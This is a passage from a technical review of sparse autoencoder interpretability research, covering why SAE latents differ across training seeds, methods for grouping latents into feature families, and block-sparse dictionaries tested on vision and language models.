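Rare features could also cause instability, since an SAE trains on fewer examples of them and representing them lowers its loss less. Unstable latents in the GPT-2 experiment fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, versus 0.44 percent for stable ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compared whole dictionaries in three small models by matching latents that are active on the same tokens. It weighted each latent by its average squared activity and let one latent match several. The weakest latents, with about 10 percent of the total weight, accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the mismatch between seeds. But rarity doesn't come close to fully explaining instability, because Paulo and Belrose found some unshared latents that fire often.

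Insufficient training explains more of the instability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with an SAE trained on 500 million. Going from 5 million to 50 million activations raised the share of closely matched latents from 2 to 29 percent, although reconstructions were already good at 5 million. More data didn't remove the instability entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent.

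Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima in the loss where training can stop. Dictionary size and other training choices also matter. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M. Fewer than 2 percent of the latents met a strict test for being shared across three seeds. Adding a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights raised this to about 35 percent of the live latents, but in one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose much less steeply than the percentage. If the 35 percent applies in that setting, the number rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from a smaller effective dictionary.

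Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same layer of the same model using SAEs with 8,192 latents. About 64 percent of the latents had a matching decoder direction in both of the other seeds when the SAEs used 64 active latents. Fewer than 10 percent of Jedryszek and Crook's latents passed a similar test without the weight penalty. The model's manifolds are the same in both studies, so this difference must come from how the researchers built and trained their SAEs.

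The type of SAE has a large effect too, as the GPT-2 experiment shows:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1 penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Rotating the tiles on an evenly filled circle also leaves the L1 loss unchanged, so if this rotation were the main cause of instability, standard SAEs should be unstable too. Arbitrary axes explain the results in the table better. The L1 penalty is lower when directions point at common values, whereas the TopK loss depends only on how well the SAE reconstructs the vector. But the standard SAE also explained less of the variance, so it may omit the parts that are hardest to reproduce.

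*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) attributes the instability of SAEs to three other properties. Non-negative strengths force a dictionary to contain opposite latents, latents that are active together may have directions that are too similar, and the encoder may be too simple to find the best combination. Changes meant to address these problems made a TopK SAE more stable and more accurate. All three problems can occur without curved features, but curved features can make the second worse. A standard theorem, which *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies to SAEs, guarantees a unique combination of m latents if every set of 2m directions is linearly independent. Three latents in one plane are linearly dependent, so they break this condition for m = 2.

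### Crowded latents

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many similar neighbours tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region would leave more freedom to rotate the directions. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Given one stable and one unstable latent at random, the more crowded one was the stable one 82 percent of the time. The one that fired more often was the stable one only 61 percent of the time.

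A crowded latent might pass the similarity test only because an unrelated direction is nearby. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 overall and 0.95 for the most crowded tenth. The second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03, so the best matches were not arbitrary directions in a shared subspace.

This check covered only stable latents, so it doesn't refute Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation of the unstable ones, and the two results may even be compatible. Latents that tile a curve finely have many close neighbours, while perpendicular axes of a large subspace have few and can change from seed to seed. The high correlations also suggest that crowded latents return to nearly the same positions. That could happen if some values are much more common than others, as with seven separate weekdays,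 because the data would then determine the tiles' positions. But Lim and colleagues didn't check whether the crowded latents lie on manifolds, and all their SAEs were trained on the text in the same order. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) notes that some studies of SAE stability vary the starting weights and others vary the order of the data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### What recurring subspaces would support

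These findings are somewhat encouraging for researchers who want to keep single directions and group them. The latents that matter most for reconstruction tend to recur, and crowded ones are especially likely to. Researchers could also still use a group whose members change from seed to seed if the group always spans the same subspace. They would need to compare whole groups, because matching latents one to one can hide partial overlaps. In one pair of SAEs, Suvorikova and colleagues matched 99 percent of the weight of a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" to a single latent in the other SAE, but the match accounted for only 55 percent of that second latent's weight.

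If SAEs trained on the same model found the same subspace but different latents within it, researchers who want geometric objects as the basic unit would have strong evidence that the latents reflect the SAE's training more than the model. A label for one of those latents might then describe nothing the model uses. None of these experiments tests this for a known curved feature. Researchers could do so by training several SAEs on one model, finding the latents for weekdays or years in each, and comparing both the latents and the subspaces they span.

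## Grouping latents into families after training

If an SAE spreads a curved feature over many latents, researchers can try to work out afterwards which latents belong together. A feature family is a set of latents that together represent one feature. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) gives an example of why families would be useful. One latent might be active when the previous word is "John" and another when it is "Mary". To change John to Mary, a researcher has to switch off the "John" latent and switch on the "Mary" latent. Doing only the first leaves the model with neither name, and doing only the second leaves it with both. But an SAE doesn't record that the two latents are alternatives.

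Grouping methods differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some compare the latents' decoder directions, and others compare the tokens on which the latents are active.

### Three latents on one curve

An invented example shows what each kind of evidence can detect. Suppose a model stores temperature on a curve in a plane, and an SAE tiles the curve with three latents: A for cold, B for mild and C for hot. Their decoder directions lie at 0, 70 and 140 degrees. Suppose also that 10 percent of tokens mention a temperature, divided equally among five stretches of the curve. A is active on the first two stretches, B on the middle three and C on the last two. Neighbouring latents therefore overlap on one stretch, and A and C are never active together.

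A fourth latent, W, represents weather reports, and its direction is perpendicular to the plane. It is active on 60 percent of the tokens that mention a temperature, wherever they fall on the curve, and on 2 percent of all other tokens. A good method should group A, B and C and leave W out.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and W | B and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | 0.34 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
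| Jaccard similarity | 0.25 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Correlation of on-off activity | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. By either measure of activity, W looks closer to both A and B than A and B look to each other. Although A and C are never active on the same token, their correlation is almost zero, because two rarely active latents would seldom coincide by chance.

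### Clustering by decoder direction

Engels and colleagues used two clustering algorithms in their search for circles. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which treats latents as points in a network, weights each link by how similar the two latents' directions are, and divides the network into as many clusters as the researcher specifies. This was difficult to run on the larger Mistral dictionary, so there they linked each latent to the two others with the most similar directions, deleted every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took each connected set of latents as a cluster. The clusters had between 2 and 1,000 latents.

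They then rebuilt the activation vectors from each cluster's latents alone, leaving out tokens on which none of those latents was active. In a test on artificial data, each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. Spectral clustering sorted the latents by plane, and the rebuilt points matched the original circles almost exactly. The test was easy, though, because the planes had no direction in common and the researchers set the number of clusters to two.

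With a cutoff of 0.5, the Mistral algorithm would leave A, B and C as three separate latents. A cutoff of 0.3 would join all three, because B links A and C. But the same cutoff applies to the whole dictionary, and in Mistral a low cutoff merged everything. When Huang and Hahn tried this algorithm on GPT-2, none of their settings gave usable groups. The algorithm mostly produced a few very large clusters and many tiny ones.

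### Clustering by subspace

Latents in the same family can lie in one low-dimensional subspace without pointing in similar directions. Levinson therefore used k-subspace clustering on Gemma-2-9B. The algorithm starts with low-dimensional subspaces chosen to be as spread out as possible. It then alternates between assigning each decoder direction to the subspace that fits it best and refitting each subspace to the directions assigned to it.

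In the invented case, this method succeeds where the cutoff of 0.5 fails. A, B and C fit one plane exactly, even though A and C point in nearly opposite directions, and W lies outside that plane. However, any two directions span a plane, so only the third latent provides evidence that the group is real. If the curve bent into a third dimension and the three directions were perpendicular, any other three latents would fit a three-dimensional subspace just as well. The method therefore needs families with more latents than dimensions. Tiling tends to produce such families, but compact capture does not, because it gives a feature only as many latents as dimensions.

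Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer trained on sequences from five independent hidden processes. The method found groups for all five without labels. On new data, the positions computed from these groups explained an average of 61 percent of the variance in the true probabilities. This was a harder test than the two circles because every token carried information about all five processes.

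### Clustering by shared activity

In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents by how often they were active together, not by their decoder directions. They recorded which latents were active on each token, counting a GPT-2 latent as active only if its strength exceeded 1.5. They then linked latents whose Jaccard similarity was above a minimum, which they raised until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. This left many latents on their own. For each remaining group, they collected text that activated it and plotted the principal components of the latents' strengths.

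One group, in a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B, is active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A central latent is active in every case, and others respond mainly to "one of", "some of" or "all of". Intermediate amounts activate a mixture: the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent in "many of", but weaker in "almost all of". The strengths shift fairly smoothly across the range of amounts, so the group gives information about amounts that no single latent does. A group of five latents in GPT-2 is active inside web addresses, and its principal components arrange single-character tokens by their position in the last part of the address.

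Both results came from searching for groups that made sense. For Gemma, Clarke and colleagues looked through plots of groups of five to seven latents for ones they could interpret, so the examples don't show how often the method works.

They also found that groups become smaller and rarer as SAEs get larger, and suggest that this behaviour belongs mainly to small SAEs with broad latents. If so, the need for grouping would shrink as dictionaries grow. But tiling would produce the same trend without reducing that need, because a larger dictionary can cover a curve with narrower tiles that overlap less. If A, B and C each covered a separate third of the temperature curve, all their Jaccard similarities would be zero and the method would find no family, even though the model's curve would be unchanged. A comparison within Gemma fits this explanation, since a similar "of" group separated the amounts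 more sharply in an SAE with 22 active latents per token than in one with about 80.

Jaccard similarity also misgroups W, because any threshold low enough to link A to B links W to both. Engels and colleagues suggest weighting each link by the higher of its cosine and Jaccard similarities, but W would still join, because its Jaccard similarity with B (0.35) is higher than the cosine similarity of A and B (0.34). Requiring both measures to be high would exclude W, but it would also break up any family whose neighbours have perpendicular directions.

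### The Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a method that could also use the fact that some latents are never active together. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and sᵢ = −1 if not, and fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between i and j. With all other latents held fixed, the odds that i is active are exp(4Jᵢⱼ) times as high when j is active as when it isn't. Two latents tend to be active together if their coupling is positive and to exclude each other if it is negative. The coupling is zero exactly when the two are independent given the states of all other latents. Ordinary correlation lacks this property, since two latents can be correlated just because both depend on a third.

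The model fits exactly when it includes only A, B and C. When C is off, the odds that A is active are 1 to 1 if B is active and 1 to 45 if it isn't, so the coupling between A and B is ln(45)/4, or 0.95. A and C are never active together, so their coupling is negative without limit, although the fitting procedure keeps it finite in practice. This is a strong link between A and C that neither Jaccard similarity nor correlation shows.

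The signs of the couplings also indicate how the SAE represents a feature. In compact capture, all the family's latents are active together, so the couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, the latents exclude each other, so the couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group by its signed cohesion, the average sign of its couplings, which runs from −1 to 1. A, B and C have two positive couplings and one negative, so their cohesion is 1/3.

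The couplings are too numerous to fit directly, so Bhalla and colleagues use an approximation that predicts each latent's state from all the others, with a penalty that keeps weak couplings at zero. They then ignore the couplings' signs and use the Louvain algorithm to search for groups of latents that are unusually strongly coupled to one another. Finally, they keep a group only if a few principal components account for most of its activity.

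The method requires a lot of data to detect exclusion. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs to check. If two latents are each active on one token in 10,000 and are independent, they are active together about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no overlap in ten million tokens is almost no evidence that they exclude each other.

Even with unlimited data, exclusion would not identify a curve. A latent for the word "Tuesday" excludes one for "Wednesday", but it excludes one for "banana" just as completely, because a token can only be one word. If seven latents each respond only to one day of the week, their couplings with one another look the same as their couplings with latents for other equally common words. Huang and Hahn treat this kind of exclusion as a sign of a shared variable, such as "the previous word", that takes one value at a time. By that standard, the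 latents for all words form one group, which may be correct but doesn't separate out the days of the week.

The model doesn't exclude W either. W tends to be active when the text mentions a temperature, and no other latent fully accounts for this, so W has positive couplings with A, B and C. More generally, the model can discount a common cause only if the SAE has a latent for that cause.

### Comparisons on language models

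Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents on Llama 3.1 8B. They used labelled data to help choose nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. A measure succeeded if it gave high similarities within each trio and low ones between trios.

| Measure | Result on the nine latents |
|---|---|
| Ising coupling | among the clearest separations |
| Probability that one latent is active when the other is | among the clearest separations |
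| Pointwise mutual information, which compares joint activity with what chance would give | not singled out as a success or failure |
| Correlation of strengths | failed |
| Cosine similarity of decoder directions | failed |

Counting how often one latent accompanies another worked about as well as the Ising model, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate method. The comparison may also be unfair to decoder similarity. If the three latents for each concept came from the greedy procedure in the reconstruction test, each was picked to explain what the previous ones had missed, which favours latents that point in different directions. In a full dictionary, other latents that lie between these could connect them, as B connects A and C. This could explain why Engels and colleagues found the weekdays by decoder similarity in two other models.

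Bhalla and colleagues then ran the whole Ising procedure, without labels, on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. They report that it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had started from. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text expresses. A search without labels can therefore find concepts that a person choosing by hand would probably not think to test. But they didn't steer the model on scientific uncertainty, so they haven't established that Llama uses this variable in its computation, only that the latents' activity follows the pattern.

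Huang and Hahn instead tested whether groups of latents match variables that a model is known to use. They compared subspaces built from SAE clusters in GPT-2 small with subspaces learned directly by their own method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM). NDM divides the activation space into perpendicular subspaces in which each point lies close to its nearest neighbor. They ran five tests on variables that earlier researchers had located in GPT-2, such as the previous word, the position of a sentence's subject and the last two digits of a year. In each test, they changed the variable in the prompt, copied the resulting activations into the original run one subspace at a time, and measured how much each swap changed the output.

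If the variable lies in one subspace, one swap should have nearly all the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if all the effects are equal and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all of the effect, and they consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. They also calculated it after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance. Averaged over the five tests, the scores were:

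| Subspaces | Effects as measured | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From SAE clusters | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Learned directly (NDM) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Simpler ways of dividing the space, such as random rotations or principal components, scored between 0.21 and 0.38 overall, so the SAE clusters contain information about GPT-2's variables. Before the adjustments, the SAE clusters concentrated the effects almost as well as the learned subspaces. Most of the gap between the two appears when the scores account for subspace size, which suggests that the SAE clusters often isolated a variable only in a larger subspace than it needed.

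However, the comparison shows only that SAE clusters divide up the whole space less well than subspaces learned for that purpose. It doesn't quite measure whether feature families work. The best setting that Huang and Hahn tabulate divided the dictionary into only ten clusters, so the average cluster held a tenth of all the latents, far more than one feature should need. They also had to turn the clusters into perpendicular subspaces, so they took the clusters in order and removed from each every direction that an earlier one already covered. If real families share directions, this step would damage the later ones. A method that recovers a few hundred good families and ignores everything else could still be useful.

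### Latents that belong to several families

The most serious obstacle may be mixed selectivity, a term from neuroscience for units that respond to more than one thing. Suppose B is also active on another 6 percent of tokens, in response to an unrelated feature. Its Jaccard similarity with A then falls from 0.25 to 0.14. B is also now linked to the other feature's latents, so a method that follows links can merge the two families through B.

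In other cases, no division into non-overlapping families is right. The earlier SAE represents three colours and three shapes with nine latents, such as "red square". Each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the four that share its colour or shape, and 0 with the other four. Grouping the latents by colour separates those that share a shape, and vice versa. Spectral clustering, k-subspace clustering and Louvain all put each latent in exactly one group, so they can't return both groupings. Only one latent is active at a time, so co-activity suggests a single family of nine.

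A single family of nine would still be useful if the researcher examined it further. Its rebuilt activations are a colour vector plus a shape vector, and if colour and shape are independent in the text, Engels and colleagues' separability test would split them. The same test would remove W from the temperature family, because W is equally likely to be active everywhere on the curve. But if weather reports mostly mentioned cold days, W and temperature would no longer be independent, and the test could treat them as one feature. To separate them, the researcher would have to intervene on the model, for example by changing the temperature and checking whether the model still treats the text as a weather report.

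Bhalla and colleagues also expect problems with dilution, the regime in which they place current SAEs. They argue that latents form well-defined groups when they all activate together or all exclude each other, but not when the two patterns are mixed, which is why they need the final check on principal components. In their artificial data, individual manifolds split into several groups when the SAE allowed many active latents. But overlap alone may not be the problem. On a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, each active on half of it, neighbours have a Jaccard similarity of 0.85, so following the links between neighbours would recover the whole ring. Grouping becomes unreliable when those latents also respond to other things.

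### The number and stability of families

Every method needs a setting that determines how large families are. Levinson set the number of clusters. The average cluster had 32 latents with 512 clusters and 21 with 768, although the model and its features were the same. Clarke and colleagues set a maximum of 200 latents, and Engels and colleagues set a similarity cutoff or a number of clusters. Huang and Hahn's overall scores for SAE clusters fell as low as 0.33 with other settings. Features differ in how many latents they use, so one setting for a whole dictionary will probably split some families and merge others. Running a method at several settings and keeping the groups that persist would help, but would miss families that appear only within a narrow range of settings.

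Families would be more convincing if different SAEs agreed on them. Bhalla and colleagues compared several types of SAE on Llama, using a method that finds the best overall match between two sets of latents. The latents' decoder directions and their activity on random text matched poorly, but their activity on points from one known manifold matched well. This suggests that different dictionaries preserve the same geometry even when they divide it differently, which is encouraging for grouping. But the researchers supplied the manifolds, and any SAEs that reconstruct the same few points accurately should agree to some extent. They also didn't test whether a grouping algorithm finds the same families in each dictionary.

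### Checking families without known answers

Researchers can check a weekday family because they know the days of the week and their order. For an unfamiliar group, they have no list of correct members or agreed shape to check against. Levinson had a language model describe the corners of each of his 13 candidate clusters 20 times and rated how consistent the descriptions were. Only one cluster earned a high rating, and it failed both of his prediction tests. Of the five clusters that passed at least one test, three had a medium rating and two had a low one. A family's geometry can therefore help prediction even when its meaning is unclear, and a clear description doesn't guarantee that it will.

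The successes so far also give little evidence of how many families the methods miss. A fairer test would fix the method's settings before choosing ordered and cyclic concepts from a list the method's designers had not used. Researchers could then measure how many of those concepts the method recovers, how many unrelated latents it adds to each family, and whether moving along the recovered curve changes the model's answers as expected. No evaluation so far combines all three measurements.

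## Dictionaries whose basic unit is a subspace

Researchers can build families into a dictionary before training instead of searching for them afterward. Each unit is then a block, a small set of directions that switch on and off together. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such dictionary, the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), and tested it on vision models. The paper comes from largely the same Goodfire group that measured dilution in Llama.

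### The block-sparse featurizer

Give each block g a set of b perpendicular directions of length one, written as the rows of a matrix D_g. In the Grassmannian BSF, one of three versions, the encoder uses these same directions to turn the activation vector x into b numbers per block:

z_g = γ x D_gᵀ

Here γ is a single learned number that corrects the overall scale. The BSF keeps the k blocks with the largest norms ‖z_g‖, sets the others to zero, and adds up the contributions:

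x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². The code is sparse across blocks because only k of them are active, but all b numbers within an active block can be nonzero. They can also be negative, since there is no ReLU.

The weekday circle fits into one block with b = 2. If the block's directions span the circle's plane, the code for a day at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ). This code always has norm 1, so the block is active for every day and reconstructs every point on the circle exactly. Two ordinary latents can't do this because their strengths can't be negative. The code's norm gives the feature's intensity, and its angle gives the day.

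The group lasso BSF, another version, replaces the cap on active blocks with a penalty on the sum of their norms, so tiling no longer helps. On the circle, a single block reaches the minimum penalty of 1, which an SAE only approaches by adding latents. More blocks in the same plane can't lower the penalty, because the lengths of several vectors never add up to less than the length of their sum. The third version, the vanilla BSF, caps the number of active blocks but learns its encoder separately and doesn't require perpendicular directions.

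Fel and colleagues also derive block sparsity from a statistical model. Each feature is present with probability π, and if present, it is equally likely to be anywhere in a b-dimensional ball. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable code minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(((1 − π)/π) × volume of the ball)

The penalty depends on how many features are present, not on where their values lie. But the derivation assumes that the values fill a solid ball, and the values of a circular feature lie only on its boundary.

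### Two methods with similar names

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar dictionary for language models, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). It selects groups of latents by norm and learns a separate encoder, like the vanilla BSF, but adds a penalty that discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs. The penalty is the sum of the singular values of D_gE_g, the matrix that maps an activation to the group's contribution, where E_g is the group's encoder. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of groups that represented a one-dimensional feature from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still more than the one they needed. Groups for eight-dimensional features still used 7.9 dimensions.

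SASA's best solution provably uses a single group that spans the feature's subspace, but the proof assumes a single feature with values spread evenly over a sphere, at most one active group, and a small enough penalty. It doesn't cover several features added together, which is the case that matters in a real model.

The group-sparse autoencoder in Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, addresses a different problem. Ordinary SAEs often use different latents for a picture and its caption, even when the underlying model gives the two similar vectors. Kaushik and colleagues train on matched pairs and add a penalty

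√(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + …

where zᵢ and wᵢ are the strengths of latent i for the picture and the caption. Two latents that each respond to one item with strength 1 cost 2, while one latent that responds to both costs only √2. The groups here are pairs of inputs, and each latent keeps a single direction, so the method does nothing for curved features.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues first tested the BSF on artificial data in 128 dimensions, with 64 one-dimensional features and 64 curved ones. Together the features need about 240 dimensions, so they are in superposition. Each data point is the sum of four features. For each feature, they found the block that best predicted when the feature was present and measured how much of the feature's variance that block recovered. For the SAE, they used a number of latents equal to the feature's embedding dimension instead of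 one block.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test independently. They gave the SAE as many parameters as the BSF and also tried grouping its latents after training.

| Average R² | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent features | Jerpelea and Ananthram, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
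| SAE, latents grouped afterwards | not tested | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

This is the most direct comparison so far between grouping latents and changing the unit. Grouping closed much of the gap when features occurred independently, but it did worse when they often occurred together, while the BSF's score didn't change. But the test favours the BSF, because the data are sums of features in small subspaces and the number of active blocks matches the true number of active features. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings, which may be why their scores are higher.

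The independent analysis also found that BSFs still split features. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, a feature could need one block or two, or not be recovered even with eight. Every feature fit into one block in at least one run. Features split even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. With eight active blocks instead of four, every feature split, which is worrying because nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model.

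Two blocks that split a feature usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, whereas in tiling they would cover different stretches of the curve. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that shared a feature through training. Both blocks began to learn the feature at about the same time, overlapped somewhat, and then moved apart. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that each block learns most from the examples on which it is active, which reinforces the differences between the two, but they don't fully understand the process.

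Their proposed fix, Tournament Top-K, considers blocks in order of norm and skips any that overlaps too much with one already chosen. If two blocks later overlap heavily, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 percent.

Unrelated features can also end up in the same block. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in a single three-dimensional block. They then tried a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks under four selection rules, and all four failed. Larger blocks tend to have larger norms and were selected too often, but dividing by the expected norm favoured small blocks too much. A correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than the ordinary BSF, but training didn't find it. Once a block has learned a feature,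 moving the feature to a better-sized block temporarily raises the loss.

Crosscoders made of blocks have a similar problem. A block can use some of its coordinates for a feature found only in model A and the others for an unrelated feature found only in model B. An ordinary crosscoder latent has one activation strength for both models, so it can combine two such features only if they always occur together. Reserving some blocks for each model made these collisions much rarer.

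### Tests on vision models

On real activations, Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so accuracy alone couldn't identify the best block size. They instead estimated how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers which blocks are active, their codes, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks reduce the bits needed to specify what is active. It takes 148 bits to specify which 16 of 4,096 three-dimensional blocks are active, but 449 bits to specify the same number of directions individually (48 of 12,288).

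On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, the Grassmannian BSF gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the vanilla BSF, the best size ranged from one to three, so single directions did best in some settings. Fel and colleagues say the differences near the optimum are small and trust only the general trend. They also held the number of blocks fixed as block size increased, so dictionaries with larger blocks had more parameters, although the description-length estimate accounts for their size.

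The average block had a stable rank between two and four, even with 16 dimensions available. Stable rank gives little weight to a block's weaker directions. By another measure, effective rank, the Grassmannian and vanilla blocks used about ten of their 16 dimensions. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a less technical account by Fel, Kowal and Byun, concludes that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional. But neither measure can distinguish one three-dimensional feature from three one-dimensional features in the same block. The result therefore shows that blocks use several dimensions, but not that most concepts are multidimensional.

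The curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 are a better example. Researchers had first found neurons that each respond to curves at certain orientations, then SAE latents that fill many of the gaps between them. A single 16-dimensional block responds to curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, the block's contribution rotates once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the block's variance, respectively.

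Olah suspected this kind of arrangement in language models, with extra planes separating neighbouring values. The second plane may also explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned 180 degrees. To rule out an artefact, the researchers replaced everything outside the first plane with noise of the same strength. The second and third patterns then fell to 0.04 percent each.

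Fel and colleagues also compared how well single units detect ImageNet classes. Blocks beat the SAE at every sparsity level, but the test fitted a direction inside each block for each class, which gives larger blocks more freedom. In the image generator SDXL, they set one block to different values and got pretzels with different shapes. The evidence for this steering is a set of images, with no measured comparison to an SAE.

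Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that embeds images and text, and found that most features were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature. Splitting therefore also occurs outside artificial data.

### Tests on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three types of SAE on GPT-2 small. Each model had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active coefficients per token. SASA's directions were divided into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token.

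| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, word families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Family member identified | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when a latent that should detect a property stays off in some cases because another latent covers them. For instance, a latent for words that begin with S might stay off for one such word that has its own latent. SASA had less absorption on both tests but reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

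The word-family comparison in the table favors SASA, because it scored a group of six SASA directions against individual SAE latents, and a larger unit leaves less for other units to absorb. With groups of two, SASA's family absorption rose to 43.4 percent, close to the best SAE's. The first-letter test scored individual coordinates, and smaller groups raised mean absorption there only from 11.3 to 13.9 percent. The identification test is fairer because it allowed each method at most six directions per family.

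SASA reduces splitting in Mistral 7B but doesn't end it. The SAE had 77 latents that responded to month names, while SASA had eight groups of eight directions each, which is still 64 directions. However, the two dominant groups accounted for 67 percent of the activity on month names, compared with 28 percent for the 12 dominant SAE latents. The months also formed a complete ring within the strongest group.

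In GPT-2, by contrast, one group responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's space. Engels and colleagues had found separate circles for days, months and years in the same layer. A plot of the group can't show whether SASA merged separate features or found a broader calendar feature that the SAE clusters had divided.

Dalili and Mahdavi also steered Mistral 7B with its month and weekday groups. Adding a vector from the month group raised the probability of a month name as the next token from 5.6 to 78.7 percent. In prompts where a month name was likely, removing the group's subspace lowered that probability from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Random vectors and vectors from the weekday group had much smaller effects. The weekday group gave similar results. But the test counted any month as a success, so it shows that the group controls whether the model names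 a month, but not whether it controls which one. Steering with a single SAE latent might do the same.

There is little evidence about BSFs on language. The unreviewed model card *bsf_070926* (2026) describes one for the language model Qwen3-8B that explained 86.5 percent of the variance. Only 362 of its 4,096 blocks were live, and about eight were always active and carried roughly half the signal. Each block had 64 dimensions, so this is weak evidence about smaller blocks. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language and video.

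### What a block leaves undescribed

The directions inside a block are arbitrary. Rotating them and the code together changes neither the reconstruction nor the norm, so a single coordinate of a block has no fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues interpret a block using the principal components of its contributions. This gives a consistent set of axes, but as with the arch of temperatures, a principal component need not be a quantity the model uses.

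A block also describes only a flat subspace, not the curve inside it. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday lies in the block's plane, has norm 0.22, and points between Tuesday and Wednesday. The BSF would therefore represent it as a weakly active day between those two, because the dictionary doesn't record that days lie only near the circle. To steer SDXL along the shapes inside its blocks, Fel and colleagues had to fit a separate map to the points that actually occur. With a BSF, researchers no longer have to search for a family of latents, but they still have to work out the family's geometry.

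### An extension of the sparse dictionary

When b = 1, the vanilla BSF is a TopK SAE whose latents can have negative strengths, and Fel and colleagues used this as their SAE baseline. They present block sparsity as part of an older field, structured sparsity. Activations are still sums of a few entries from a long list, so BSFs extend the sparse dictionary. Olah's argument about weights still applies, because a matrix acts on a block by acting on each of its b directions. A researcher has b vectors to follow for each block instead of one.

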